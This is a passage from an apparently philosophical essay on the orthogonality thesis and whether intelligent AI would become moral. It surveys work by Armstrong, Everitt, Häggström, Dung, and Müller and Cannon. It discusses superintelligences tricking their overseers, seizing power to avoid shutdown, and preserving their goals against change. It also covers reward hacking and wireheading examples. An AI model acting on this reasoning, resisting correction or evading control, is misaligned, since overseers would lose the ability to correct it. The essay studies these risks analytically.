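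The idea of an overriding desire seems the best of these, but it needs a separate argument that the desire would stay strong as the agent becomes more intelligent. The suggestion about missing beliefs is harder to accept if those beliefs are true and a superintelligence could discover them. It also raises the dispute over whether moral facts can motivate an agent. The alien system helps only if people could give it any goal, which is the point in question. All three show how the thesis could be true without Hume's theory of motivation, but none is much evidence that it is true.

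Yudkowsky relies on a different idea of Hume's, that nobody can derive a statement about what *ought* to be from statements about what *is*. He needs only the weaker claim that people can settle ordinary factual questions without first settling what is good. For example, someone can find out whether the sun is shining without deciding whether to go outside. How many paperclips a policy would produce and which policy would produce a great many are also factual questions. An agent could therefore answer every question it needed to without considering what is good.

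On Yudkowsky's argument, a paperclip maximiser that took a person apart for their atoms would not be disagreeing with that person about the value of human life, because it would not have considered the matter. Its behaviour would not be evidence that morality is a matter of taste, so someone can accept the argument and still believe that paperclips are objectively worthless.

### From ideal agents to ones people could build

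In *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013), Armstrong tries to extend the argument from idealised planners to machines that people could build. In a note on an early version, he says he is arguing against the instinct that a smart enough AI would work out the right morality and all would be well. He would consider the paper a success if it forced people who believe this to argue for it instead of assuming it.

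He begins with AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent that learns from rewards. If someone can measure progress towards a goal, they can turn the measurement into a reward signal, and no other agent collects reward better than AIXI, give or take a fixed amount. The same design works for every signal. But no computer could run AIXI, and even the simplified versions that a computer could run would need absurd amounts of computing power.

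Like AIXI-tl, though, AIXI maximizes only its reward. If it got a point whenever a camera saw a paperclip, it might score highest by tampering with the camera. So AIXI supports the claim that intelligence can serve any *reward* better than the claim that it can serve any *goal*. Armstrong's other ideal agent gives better support for the claim about goals. He imagines a vast computer outside the universe that predicts the results of every action and advises an obedient agent inside the universe. The agent could ask for advice on making real paperclips.

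Armstrong moves from these ideals to something physically possible by supposing that an ideal agent, which could not itself exist, sets out to design an AI that could exist in our world and would pursue the agent's goal. This argument is incomplete, because even the best real-world AI with that goal, which a perfect designer would find, might be mediocre.

By early 2017, Yudkowsky notes, researchers had specified agents that could reason about their own successors and keep whatever goal they started with. The computing time these agents needed grew roughly doubly exponentially with the size of the statements they considered. Anyone who claims that every AI will end up valuing all sapient life would have to believe that researchers can find efficient versions of these agents for protecting life but not for making paperclips. There is no known reason for such a difference. Better methods of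 search and prediction generally help with many goals at once, although this argument is not a proof.

Armstrong then asks what people could build if they could build a human-level AI at all. He thinks they could at least copy the goals of any human being who ever lived, for instance by making a digital copy of that person's brain. The range would already include saints, serial killers, firefighters and "instinctive accountants". Designers could then go further:

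- They could reward a copy of the saint for ever more saintly behaviour.
- They could take a charity worker who is devoted to saving distant lives and replace "saving lives" with "making paperclips".
- They could build an agent that exists only to thwart some other agent, even one that has died.
- They could combine two agents and have them negotiate a joint goal.

Armstrong concludes that people could almost certainly give a human-level AI any goal that human beings can understand. The argument from copying is strong, since every such pairing of goal and ability has already existed in a person. The charity worker example is more doubtful, as he admits, because nobody knows whether a human-like mind would survive the operation.

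The thesis is harder to defend for superintelligence, because people would have to reach it by some process, such as an AI improving itself over many rounds, and that process might change the AI's goal. Armstrong answers that the designers would try to prevent this. A team with an immoral goal would program its AI to ignore morality and use every trick it knew to stop the AI's goals from drifting. He also repeats an online commenter's joking question about how good a chess computer would have to get before it started feeding the hungry, though a chess computer is not a general intelligence.

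### What someone who denies the thesis has to accept

Armstrong gives two lists of claims that anyone who denies the thesis must accept. One concerns agents that could exist in the real world, whoever made them. It commits a critic to saying that there is some manageable goal G that no efficient algorithm could have, and that no society, human or alien, could achieve G even if it were highly motivated to do so. The list has seven items, but Armstrong says the later ones all follow from the claim about algorithms, so the seven should count as a single commitment.

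The item about societies is the most vivid. Armstrong thinks denying it goes against everything we know about human nature, and people have certainly pursued very strange projects. But they usually did it for money, glory or God. A society that makes paperclips for the aliens' money has paperclips as an instrumental goal, and the thesis is about final goals. Armstrong's working definition blurs this distinction, because it counts an agent as having a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting points, such as making ice cream in any circumstances. The paid society would meet this definition only until the aliens stopped paying. So this item needs the same extra premise as the story about the aliens, that a mind could pursue as an end what another mind does only as a means.

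The other list concerns superintelligences that people could design. A critic must accept, among other things, that some beings could build a superintelligence but not one that shared their goal. The critic must also accept that a superintelligence would always trick its overseers, and that no method of controlling its goals would ever work.

These problems are most serious for convergence, the view that all such superintelligences would end up with one of a few goals. For convergence to be true, nearly every team with nearly every goal would have to fail, even if it saw the danger coming and tried to prevent it. Incompleteness, the view that large categories of goals are out of reach, could be true even if teams failed only with goals that are especially hard to specify or measure. Armstrong concedes that his argument works against incompleteness only "in a weaker fashion".

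He has another argument that does count against incompleteness. Suppose people could build an Oracle, a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the world. They could connect it to a human-level AI with goal G, which would ask what each possible action would lead to and choose the one that best served G. The combined system would be a superintelligence with goal G. If people can give a human-level AI almost any goal, they could give a superintelligence almost any goal too. A critic would have to say that nobody could ever build an Oracle.

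The critic might be willing to say that, because answering hard questions takes decisions about what to investigate, and perhaps a system can't make those decisions well without goals of its own. Armstrong points out that any superintelligence must be able to predict the results of its actions. It would be strange if this general skill vanished whenever the goal changed. That seems right, but it doesn't follow that people could separate the skill from the goals that came with it. The combined system would also be limited by the questions its human-level half thought to ask. The list therefore counts against incompleteness, but someone who holds that view can resist it more easily than someone who believes in convergence.

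Yudkowsky reports, with some caution about the wording, that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gives significant probability to one such view, that only some goals can remain stable in powerful AI systems. One reason might be that trainers can properly supervise only goals about a system's own sense data. Christiano doesn't think this is the most likely possibility. If it were true, the thesis would fail for the superintelligences people could build, but the goals ruled out might include those friendly to human beings, so a successful refutation could be bad news.

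### Goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence

Some goals inherently conflict with intelligence. Besides the wish to be stupid, Armstrong gives the example of an agent that wants to impress people who want it to be much less efficient. Another example comes from mathematical logic. Any consistent reasoning system of a certain kind has a true statement that it cannot prove, called its Gödel statement. An agent might want to prove the Gödel statement of a more intelligent version of itself, but if it became that version, it could not prove the statement. Olle Häggström also examines self-referential contradictions in *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2019).

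These cases count against the possibility claim itself, at least when someone states it without exceptions. There are many of them, because anyone can add "and be stupid" to any goal. But each of these goals has an ordinary version without that clause, and people worry about the ordinary versions, such as maximising paperclips.

### Agents that gain by changing their goals

An agent usually has a reason to keep its goals. Yudkowsky imagines someone offering Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi refuses because he doesn't want people killed and can foresee that he would kill them if he took the pill. A paperclip maximiser would similarly refuse to become benevolent, because it would then make fewer paperclips.

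In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) worked out when this reasoning holds. At each step, the agent in their model chooses both an action in the world and the utility function it will use next. They compared three ways the agent might value the future.

A "hedonistic" agent scores future events by whatever utility function it will have at the time. Its best move is to adopt a function that gives every situation the top score of 1. If each later step counts for γ times as much as the one before, where γ is less than 1, its total is then

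1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ)

and no other policy can beat that. An "ignorant" agent uses its current utility function but overlooks the fact that changing the function would change its later behaviour. It has no preference either way, so it might ruin itself by accident. A "realistic" agent uses its current function and also foresees how it would behave after a change. Everitt and colleagues proved that if a realistic agent starts out acting optimally, any changes it makes to itself will leave its later choices just as good by its *original* goal.

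Their example is a chess-playing agent that finds a bug that lets it set its own utility to 1 forever. The hedonistic agent uses the bug. The realistic agent leaves it alone, because a version of itself that valued every result equally would win fewer games. Hibbard had already shown in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) that an agent of this kind can do as well as possible without ever modifying itself. The later proof covers every optimal policy, including those that break ties at random. Intelligence therefore does not guarantee that an agent will keep its goal, because that depends on how the agent values its future.

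Everitt and colleagues assume that an agent's utility function does not affect what it observes. They call this mainly a technical assumption, but it excludes any world in which others can see the agent's goals and react to them. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) consider such cases in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*.

They argue that an agent can sometimes serve its current goal better by changing that goal, because changing only its behaviour may not be enough. In their example, a villain with a gun and a scanner that reads utility functions will destroy everything the agent values unless it changes what it wants. The agent can't fool the scanner by pretending. In less dramatic cases, changing the goal is likely to help only if the agent cares how others treat it and those others can see at least some of its goals.

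Bargaining can give an agent a reason to change its own preferences. Suppose two agents must agree on how to split $100, or both get nothing. If one visibly makes itself hate any share below $80, the other will probably settle for $20, though if both do this, neither gets anything. A paperclip maximiser that expects to meet enemies could also make itself detest green paperclips. Its enemies would then make green paperclips to hurt it, and so serve its original goal of having more paperclips.

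An agent can change its goals in a series of steps that each seem sensible, yet end up working against its original goal. Suppose a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance, and each agrees to care equally about both products. They then meet a powerful agent that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its values. Because they now value both products equally, the extra thumbtacks they could make in peace outweigh the loss of every paperclip. They agree, and the former paperclip maximiser now wants to get rid of paperclips. Miller and colleagues suggest that it should have made its first change on condition that it would never accept a later one that was worse by its original goal. They add that allies will trust an agent less if its earlier goals have left its current ones easy to change.

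The January 2020 draft of the paper illustrates the pressure among closely matched rivals with a story that one author tells his game theory students. A starving city asks Lord Voldemort for help. He destroys the remaining food, then promises to free 70% of the people from the need to eat, choosing those who have mutilated themselves the most. If the survivors would be much better off than dead, some of those facing starvation would cut themselves a little more to take their places, so nearly everyone ends up dead or close to it. Rival AI systems might similarly give up nearly everything they cared about in order to survive.

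This result holds only if the agents compete for scarce resources, falling slightly behind is fatal, they all have the same technology, and they fail to agree on limits. Even then, they might not all end up with the same goal. If aggressive agents do well against passive ones but badly against each other, a mixture of the two could last.

These examples count against the claim about every environment but not the possibility claim, and the title of the published version adds the word "strong". They also count against the no-correlation claim, because a more intelligent agent would probably understand game theory better and so change its goals differently. It is less clear that they affect the no-extra-difficulty claim. An agent devoted to kindness would also gain by making its promises believable. But if its neighbours already liked its goals, it would have less to change than a paperclip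 maximiser, so an unpopular goal could be an extra disadvantage among other agents. According to the published abstract, nothing in the analysis weakens arguments about the risks of advanced AI.

### Competition and the survival of simple goals

In April 2026 a writer using the name lumpenspace posted *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* on the forum LessWrong. Lumpenspace grants that a highly intelligent paperclip maximiser is possible, but argues against expecting a mind that keeps improving itself to stay tied to a crude goal it picked up in training.

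Lumpenspace's argument builds on the philosopher Nick Land. Intelligence helps an animal in nearly every way of life, whereas a claw helps in only one. Lumpenspace concludes that agents whose goals lead directly to more intelligence and more options will tend to beat agents that want something else. Gaining intelligence and options would therefore start as a means to other goals and become a goal in itself.

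One reply is that a paperclip maximiser with rivals has good reason to delay making paperclips. It could spend all its resources on becoming more intelligent until the contest was over, and meanwhile act much like an agent that valued intelligence for its own sake. Lumpenspace anticipates this reply and says the test is whether an agent's motives last over a long period as it reflects on them and its picture of the world changes. The main evidence for this view is human beings, whose urge to explore the next valley has grown into a project to map the faint radiation left over from the early universe. Goals therefore seem to broaden as intelligence grows.

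That is a fair reason to expect some drift, but a weaker reason to expect it in one particular direction. "Intelligence" is a rough human idea too, and an agent devoted to it would have to keep deciding what counted as more of it. Lumpenspace thinks that agents seeking power deal more directly with reality, but doesn't show that their goals would be easier to carry through a change of concepts. People also keep many of their goals through such changes, as when a student learns that a table is mostly empty space and still wants to eat dinner at it.

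One commenter doubted that competition favours intelligence. Ants thrive because they are closely adapted to their surroundings, even though evolution improves them slowly. If small, simple programs could copy themselves using almost no resources and adopt one another's useful tricks, huge numbers of them might beat a few very clever agents. Lumpenspace answered that ants aren't competing with people for control of the future, and that people could change the ants' environment faster than the ants could adapt. This answer works for ants but is much weaker for programs that change quickly.

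The selection argument bears on the likelihood claim because it concerns which goals would survive among AI systems that people build and put in competition. Neither the possibility claim nor Yudkowsky's strong form depends on an agent outcompeting others, so someone can accept both and still expect competition to strongly favour some goals.

Lumpenspace regards the case of a single winner as the crux. An agent with a crude goal might gain a decisive lead early, eliminate its rivals and never face the competition that was supposed to erode its goal. Lumpenspace replies that such an agent would still have to repair itself, control its descendants and prepare for threats it couldn't foresee. These tasks would give it reasons to remain intelligent, but a paperclip maximiser could act on the same reasons in order to make paperclips.

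## Whether a highly intelligent agent would come to act morally

Some critics of the orthogonality thesis think that a highly intelligent agent would not go on making paperclips, because it would discover that paperclips aren't worth making. Their argument has three premises:

1. There are moral facts.
2. A sufficiently intelligent agent would discover them.
3. Anyone who grasps a moral fact is moved to act on it.

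They conclude that a sufficiently intelligent agent would act morally.

Moral realism is the view that moral facts exist and do not depend on what anyone thinks or wants. If cruelty to animals is wrong in this sense, it would still be wrong in a society where everyone enjoyed it. Moral internalism, which lies behind the last premise, is the view that whoever sincerely judges an act to be right is thereby at least somewhat motivated to do it. Externalists think someone could sincerely judge that they ought to give to charity and feel no pull towards doing so, because the pull comes from a separate wish to do what is right.

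This is a version of the objection that an intelligent agent would acquire beliefs that necessarily motivate it. Bostrom used Hume to answer that objection, and *Superintelligence 9*, a discussion of Bostrom's book, calls it the "motivating belief objection". If moral realism is true, there are true moral beliefs that might motivate an agent in this way. Häggström considered moral realism as a challenge to the thesis in *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, and he has since named the full set of conditions the "Moral Realism Tall Order".

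Even internalism is not quite enough to show that a highly intelligent agent would act morally, since a strong desire for paperclips could override a weak moral motive. The argument also needs the premise that the moral motive must be stronger than the agent's competing desires.

### Moral realism is compatible with the thesis

Someone can accept the orthogonality thesis and still believe in moral facts, though people sometimes assume otherwise. For example, they can believe that slavery is objectively wrong and that a clever slave trader could know this and carry on trading. In the online discussion *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid*, a commenter who is "very much a moral realist" takes this view of AI. The commenter grants that a superintelligence would work out that making paperclips is morally wrong, and asks how knowing this would change its behavior.

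Moral realism does not by itself refute the orthogonality thesis. A realist might hold that no amount of intelligence guarantees knowledge of the moral facts, or that an agent could know them and not care. On either view, a highly intelligent agent could still have maximising paperclips as its final goal.

*Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (Dung, 2024) cites the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers. Among those working on the nature of morality, 65.35% accepted or leaned towards moral realism, 41.18% towards internalism and 44.80% towards externalism. If the same people answered both questions, between about 7% and 41% favoured both realism and internalism. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to be externalists, which would make a high figure less likely. Many internalists also hold a weaker version of the view than the argument needs.

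### Whether intelligence would reveal the moral facts

Realists who make this argument give little weight to the fact that people can imagine a brilliant paperclip maximiser. People can also imagine a being that reasons perfectly about everything except evolution, which it rejects, and a few clever people are like this. But nobody expects a superintelligence to be a creationist, because the abilities that let it understand chemistry and geology would also lead it to accept evolution. Realists say that an agent far more intelligent than any person would likewise work out that happiness is worth pursuing and paperclips are not.

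They make a similar comparison with mathematics. An AI capable of taking over the world would surely know calculus, and would know that no bachelor is married. These truths are found by reasoning rather than observation, so an agent that can find them might be able to find moral truths too. Human evolution gives this idea some support. Natural selection favoured people who left descendants, yet it gave them a general ability to reason, which they have used to prove theorems and to question their own instincts.

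Disagreement among clever people about ethics doesn't show that a superintelligence would understand it no better than we do. Clever people also disagree about whether consciousness is purely physical, yet most of us would expect a superintelligence to answer that question better than we do.

The creationist comparison is fair against anyone who relies on imagination alone, but a paperclip maximiser differs from a creationist because it needn't believe anything false. A creationist agent's false belief will lead it to wrong predictions about other things, such as the order of fossils in the rocks and bacteria becoming resistant to drugs. As it gets better at prediction, it will have more and more reason to give the belief up. A paperclip maximiser could agree that paperclips are worthless, in whatever sense the realist has in mind, and still predict the price of steel perfectly.

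A mistake in arithmetic tends to produce a contradiction or a practical failure, such as a collapsed bridge, whereas a false moral view may be perfectly consistent. On one philosophical view, there are many coherent sets of beliefs, and careful reasoning leads an agent towards one of them. Where the agent ends up would then depend on where it started, and a coherent false morality may look just like the true one to an agent who holds it. The moral realist can answer that reasoning also lets us see new truths, as well as making our existing beliefs consistent. It is hard to test on humans how much the starting point matters, because nearly all of them start with some sympathy for others and a dislike of pain.

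Human beings may not have discovered any moral facts. According to evolutionary debunking arguments, people have their moral beliefs because those beliefs helped their ancestors survive and reproduce, and the beliefs would have helped whether or not they were true. Dale and Saad argue in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* that these arguments make it harder even to state the problem of giving AI the right values. If our moral beliefs are unreliable, we are also poor evidence that intelligence leads to the discovery of moral facts. An AI might escape our evolutionary biases, but it might still have no better access to moral facts than we do.

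### The man who doesn't care about future Tuesdays

Bostrom supposes, for the sake of argument, that there are objective moral facts and that fully comprehending them necessarily motivates an agent to act on them. Even then, he argues, an agent could plan superbly while lacking "some faculty required for the full comprehension" of those facts. By his definition, such an agent would be highly intelligent even if it was not fully rational.

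His model is Parfit's man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. Suppose this man needs an operation, and can have it on Tuesday with hours of agony or on Wednesday with a brief ache. He books Tuesday. Parfit specifies that the man has made no factual mistake. He knows that Tuesday's operation will hurt much more, that he will be the one in pain, and that "Tuesday" is just a label on a calendar. He may also have found the best surgeon in the country and planned the journey flawlessly.

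Some realists use the same man against the orthogonality thesis. They say that if he were fully rational, he would see that the day of the week has nothing to do with how bad a pain is, and that a superintelligence would likewise see that paperclips don't matter. Parfit did think the man was irrational, but he invented him to attack the theory that being rational just means acting consistently on whatever you want. The example only works because the man already has the facts and reasons well from them. If learning something could cure him, he would merely be ignorant, and the example wouldn't count against that theory. It therefore suggests that a very intelligent agent can still have irrational wants. Realists who assume that a superintelligence would be rational in Parfit's sense, which requires rational wants as well as good reasoning, are assuming what they need to prove.

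The man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays is an imperfect example of a superb planner, because he cares about his pain in the normal way once Tuesday arrives. If he paid £10 on Sunday to move an operation from Wednesday to Tuesday, he would gladly pay another £10 on Tuesday morning to move it back, leaving him £20 poorer with the operation on its original date. A better planner would foresee this and find a way to stop himself from changing the date again. A paperclip maximiser doesn't have this problem, because its goal stays the same from day to day.

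*The domain of orthogonality* raises a more serious difficulty for Bostrom's reply. An agent that wants to turn the world into paperclips has to predict what people will do, because they will try to stop it. People's behaviour depends partly on their morals, so an agent that couldn't comprehend morality would predict them badly. If moral facts motivate whoever comprehends them, then learning enough to defeat people would also make the agent unwilling to harm them. The essay concludes that a large part of Bostrom's graph would be empty, including the part that people worry about most.

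The essay notes some ways its argument could fail. The agent might be so powerful that it needn't care what people do, or its knowledge of morality might be only implicit and so fail to motivate it. A simpler objection is that to predict people, an agent needs to know what they *think* is right, rather than what is right. An atheist historian can predict when pilgrims will fast and where they will travel without believing in their god. One could reply that people sometimes see for themselves that something is wrong in a situation nobody has met before, and that only an agent that could see it too could predict what they would do. But a good enough model of human psychology would presumably predict that as well.

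### Whether moral judgements have to motivate

Internalism bears on whether a superintelligence that could answer any moral question correctly would care about the answers. Dung argues that internalism is much less reassuring than it seems.

The standard challenge to internalism is the amoralist, a person who understands moral theory very well and isn't moved by it. An amoralist could be a professor of moral philosophy who writes excellent papers on the duty to help strangers but never feels any urge to help anyone. Psychopaths may be real examples. Strong internalists usually accept that such people could exist, but deny that the professor *sincerely judges* that people ought to help strangers. On one account, the professor uses "ought" as if in inverted commas, to mean roughly "what other people call a duty". On another, the professor isn't really competent with moral words.

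Dung applies this to a machine that states that killing is wrong and then, without hesitation, turns everyone into paperclips. Strong internalism allows for such a machine and implies only that it didn't sincerely judge killing to be wrong, which Dung calls "not comforting."

His point shows that the original argument is ambiguous about what it means to "grasp" a moral fact. If it means being able to say which acts are right and explain why, a superintelligence could probably do it. But the professor can do it too, so someone can grasp a moral fact without being motivated by it. If it means making a judgement that counts as sincere only when it motivates, then anyone who grasps a moral fact is motivated by definition, but intelligence alone may not be enough to grasp one. The argument works only if both premises are true under the same meaning.

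A determined realist could argue that the professor may be missing some knowledge, such as a full understanding of what it is like for a stranger to suffer, and that anyone who had it would want to help. That would make internalism a substantial claim about minds instead of a claim about how to use the word "judgement". It would also make Bostrom's question about the missing faculty more pressing, because if the professor can reason brilliantly about everything else without this knowledge, it isn't obvious why a machine couldn't.

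Dung assumes strong internalism to make his task harder. Many internalists hold only that a moral judgement motivates people who meet some further condition, such as being psychologically normal or practically rational, and an AI might not meet it. Many also allow that other motives can override the moral one.

In *Meta-ethics and AI*, the philosopher Shang Lu (2026) proposes that an AI would have ethics of its own only if it could work out moral principles for itself, intended to act on them, and could revise them when it found inconsistencies. Lu compares following programmed morals to Deep Blue, which relied on rules that people had supplied, and having one's own morals to the Go program AlphaGo, whose successors found new strategies by playing against themselves. On Lu's account, a system that excelled at moral theory but did not intend to act on it would not yet have ethics of its own.

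### Why an agent might keep the goals it has

Human beings sometimes change what they care about after thinking it over. Dung argues that a superintelligence would also be able to reconsider its goals, but would usually have no reason to change them, just as Gandhi had no reason to take the pill. A paperclip maximiser might understand that becoming moral would be better by moral standards, but it would choose according to how many paperclips would result.

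In a plain-language summary of his paper *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, Dung gives the example of a footballer who wants his team to win. If the footballer stopped wanting this, he might join the other side, and his team would be less likely to win.

The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a paperclip maximiser couldn't see that ecosystems matter more than paperclips by some deeper measure of value, and switch to protecting them. Häggström answered that the goal of such a machine would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier, not simply to make paperclips. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, he admits that this answer has "a bit of circularity to it". It assumes that an intelligent agent can have a stable final goal of making paperclips, which would be impossible if all the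 premises of the moral argument were true.

The same difficulty affects Dung's argument. It shows why an agent wouldn't *choose* to become moral, but internalists say that sincerely judging an act to be right is enough to move someone, without any choice to be moved. Dung relies on the principle that something can motivate a superintelligence only if it serves the goals the system already has. This principle is close to Hume's view of motivation, and these internalists reject it. So the argument for goal preservation can't defeat internalism on its own, and Dung's case against internalism depends on the discussion of the amoralist.

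Goal preservation might still matter if an agent could foresee such a change. A paperclip maximiser that expected moral philosophy to change its goal could avoid the subject, or hand any necessary ethical research to a separate program and read only the practical results. This would work only if it could recognise the danger before it understood enough ethics to change.

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, deny that rationality requires agents to preserve their goals. A rational agent has to take the necessary means to its goals, but they argue that dropping a goal doesn't violate this requirement at any point, because the agent no longer has the goal once it has dropped it. If the footballer stops caring about his team, he isn't being irrational when he misses training the next day.

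This is a good objection to the claim that dropping a goal is always irrational. It is weaker when the agent chooses between whole futures by how many paperclips they contain. When that agent decides whether to change its goal, it still wants paperclips, and it can foresee that changing will leave fewer of them. The "realistic" agent that Everitt and colleagues described reasons this way. An agent that cared only about its next action might have no such reason to protect its goal. In any case, Southan and his co-authors make a claim about what rationality requires and don't predict what any particular AI will do.

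Moral realism could give an agent another reason not to change its goals. In an online discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, a co-author points out that an agent might refuse to adopt a goal that would later lead it to do something it believed was wrong. But this would be a moral reason, so it can't support the claim that agents with nearly any goal will protect that goal.

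People do change their deepest goals, and Dung offers two replies to this objection. The first is that people's final goals may really be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody reasons themselves out of. The second is that AI systems may differ from people, because their final goals might come from a training process separate from their reasoning. The first reply seems strained, since a soldier who becomes a pacifist appears to have changed more than how he gets food and oxygen. The second is more plausible, but it depends on how people build AI systems.

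Dung gives some evidence from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to act in ways that earn a numerical reward. Researchers have trained capable systems on very simple rewards, and some of these systems have learned to collect points in a video game by moving in circles instead of playing as intended. Dung leaves open whether training on very simple rewards could also produce a system that can solve a wide range of difficult real-world problems.

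The philosopher Peter Railton has suggested one reason why a highly intelligent agent might come to act morally. Learning to notice what matters for knowledge and learning to notice what matters ethically may depend on each other, so that nobody could easily remove an AI's moral sensitivity without damaging its general intelligence. Railton cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths as evidence. Dung answers that this concerns moral ability, whereas the orthogonality thesis concerns goals. That reply seems inadequate if being sensitive to ethical considerations includes being moved by them. Railton is describing what would tend to happen by default, and he doesn't claim that an immoral superintelligence is impossible, so his suggestion bears mainly on how likely one is.

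### Two meanings of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object to how the thesis is used in the usual argument about AI risk. In their reconstruction, the first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. The conclusion is that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk, meaning that it could lead to human extinction. They think both premises are true on the right interpretation, but that "intelligence" means something different in each.

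Müller and Cannon think that people who say a superintelligence would escape human control are imagining an agent like us but better at everything. Such an agent would have general intelligence, which includes the ability to reflect on one's goals. People who defend the orthogonality thesis mean instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a goal that someone else has set. If "intelligence" changes meaning between these two premises, the conclusion doesn't follow.

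The obvious fix is to use one meaning of "intelligence" throughout, and Müller and Cannon try both meanings. If intelligence is general, they see no reason to think it can be combined with every goal. A person brought up to count grains of sand could ask whether the counting was worth doing and stop, and a superintelligence should be at least as able to do so.

Müller and Cannon doubt that an AI would be dangerous if its intelligence is instrumental. A chess program plays better than any human, but it has no information about anything beyond the board. To threaten anyone, it would have to realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that controlling the electricity supply would help. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. A dangerous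 AI would have to think like the general. They ask why an AI that can step back from the board to think about electricity couldn't step back further and consider whether winning at chess matters.

Müller and Cannon imagine a program called AlphaGo+++ that wants to win at Go. People who worry about AI expect it to have thoughts such as "I should kill all humans because that would improve my chances of winning." They don't seem to expect it to think that some things are more important than winning at Go, or that keeping a promise is better than breaking it. Müller and Cannon find it arbitrary to expect the first kind of thought but not the second.

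Häggström replies that the program could have all of these thoughts. He argues that a superintelligence must be able to reflect on its final goal, since people can, though he is unsure how often it would. He expects it would rarely change the goal as a result, except in special situations such as bargaining with other powerful agents.

He also points out that a thought can be "accessible" to an agent in two senses. The agent may be able to consider it, or may also be able to conclude that it is true. A superintelligence can consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, but it is too intelligent to believe it. The thought that killing all humans has negative utility may be false if "utility" means the number of Go games the program wins. If "utility" means something like pleasure minus suffering, the thought may well be true, and the program could conclude that it is. But this would not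 give the program a reason to stop, because its goals don't include increasing pleasure or reducing suffering.

A commenter in *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid* describes what this might be like from the inside. Imagine you are certain that everyone you love is in a secret prison and that you are in a simulation, surrounded by characters who feel nothing. The simulation contains a game of Go. If white wins, everybody goes free, and if black wins, everybody will suffer forever. You would happily bribe or rob the characters to help white win. You could consider whether winning by superior play would be more honourable, but the thought would make no difference to you. The example gives you a strong moral reason to care about the game, so it can't prove that a mind could care about Go for its own sake. But it shows how someone could understand all the thoughts on the list and still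 concentrate on winning.

Häggström has the better argument on this point. A Go program would think about electricity because doing so helps it win. Asking whether winning matters usually wouldn't help it win, and even if it did ask, it would need some standard by which to answer. So the line between these two kinds of thinking, which Müller and Cannon call arbitrary, has a fairly simple explanation. They are also wrong to say that the thesis "denies any relation between intelligence and the ability to reflect on goals". The thesis is about which final goals an intelligent agent could have, and is compatible with every superintelligence being an expert at reflecting on its goals.

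The charge of ambiguity also has a straightforward answer. "Intelligence" can be defined as the ability to predict and plan in the real world, including the ability to work out what is relevant to a problem. An agent with enough of this ability might escape human control, but the definition leaves open what it would do afterward. The word can therefore have the same meaning in both premises. Häggström goes further and suggests that all intelligence is instrumental, because he can't think of any part of it that wouldn't serve some goal. His reply doesn't need this stronger claim, and a realist would object that the ability to see what is worth wanting is a part of intelligence that isn't instrumental.

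Müller and Cannon consider an AI with moral insight but no moral motivation. They object that this is an extra assumption that needs defending. That is a fair demand of anyone who predicts that AI *will* lack moral motivation, but less fair of someone who says only that it might. Anyone who rules out that possibility has to defend the premise that moral insight always brings enough motivation to act on it.

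In the online discussion, one of the paper's two authors argues that people who picture AI as purely instrumental need to explain how this applies to the machines actually being built, not just to the standard theory of rational choice. Häggström's reply works best for an agent with one clear, fixed goal. An AI with several vague and conflicting goals might have to reflect on them just to decide what to do, and its goals could change as a result.

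Even so, reflection wouldn't necessarily make the agent moral. Another commenter in the discussion imagines an American nationalist and a Chinese nationalist becoming more and more intelligent. Each might drop some bad arguments but keep the same loyalty, since it came from their history and not from an argument. Reflection could also come too late. An AI might destroy all life, spend thirty million years proving theorems about Go, and only then conclude that Go doesn't matter.

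### What a moral superintelligence might do

If all the premises of the moral argument were true, and the moral motive always outweighed an agent's other motives, the orthogonality thesis would not hold for highly intelligent agents. People might still not be safe, because their safety would depend on what the moral facts are.

Häggström recalls a case from Bostrom's 2014 book. Suppose the right act is always the one that produces the most pleasure. A superintelligence that acted on this would want to turn as much matter as possible into "hedonium", the arrangement of matter that produces the most pleasure per kilogram per second. Human brains are very unlikely to be that arrangement, so it would take them apart. Bostrom's suggested compromise, for people who could choose a superintelligence's values, is to let it convert nearly all of the accessible universe but set aside the Milky Way for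 us. Müller and Cannon also allow that human extinction might be the ethically best outcome, though they don't endorse this view. They add that if it is the best outcome, people should probably not call it a "risk".

Häggström is sceptical that all the premises are true together, but he thinks people should give the possibility some probability between zero and one. If that probability is *t*, the overall risk of catastrophe from superintelligence is

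risk = *t* × *m* + (1 − *t*) × *n*

where *m* is the risk if every superintelligence would act morally, and *n* is the risk if intelligence doesn't guarantee this. To take some invented numbers, let *t* be 20% and *n* be 10%. If a moral superintelligence would never harm people, *m* is zero and the overall risk is 8%. If there is a 5% chance that morality would require something catastrophic for us, the overall risk is 9%.

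## Intelligence and crime among people, and what follows from it

Most arguments about whether intelligence makes an agent moral rely on imaginary agents, such as a paperclip maximiser that understands ethics and ignores it. But researchers can also study how intelligence relates to behaviour in real people. On average, people who score higher on intelligence tests commit fewer crimes. Some critics of the orthogonality thesis take this as evidence that intelligence gives an agent better goals, and so expect a superintelligence to behave better than any human.

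### Evidence from military conscripts

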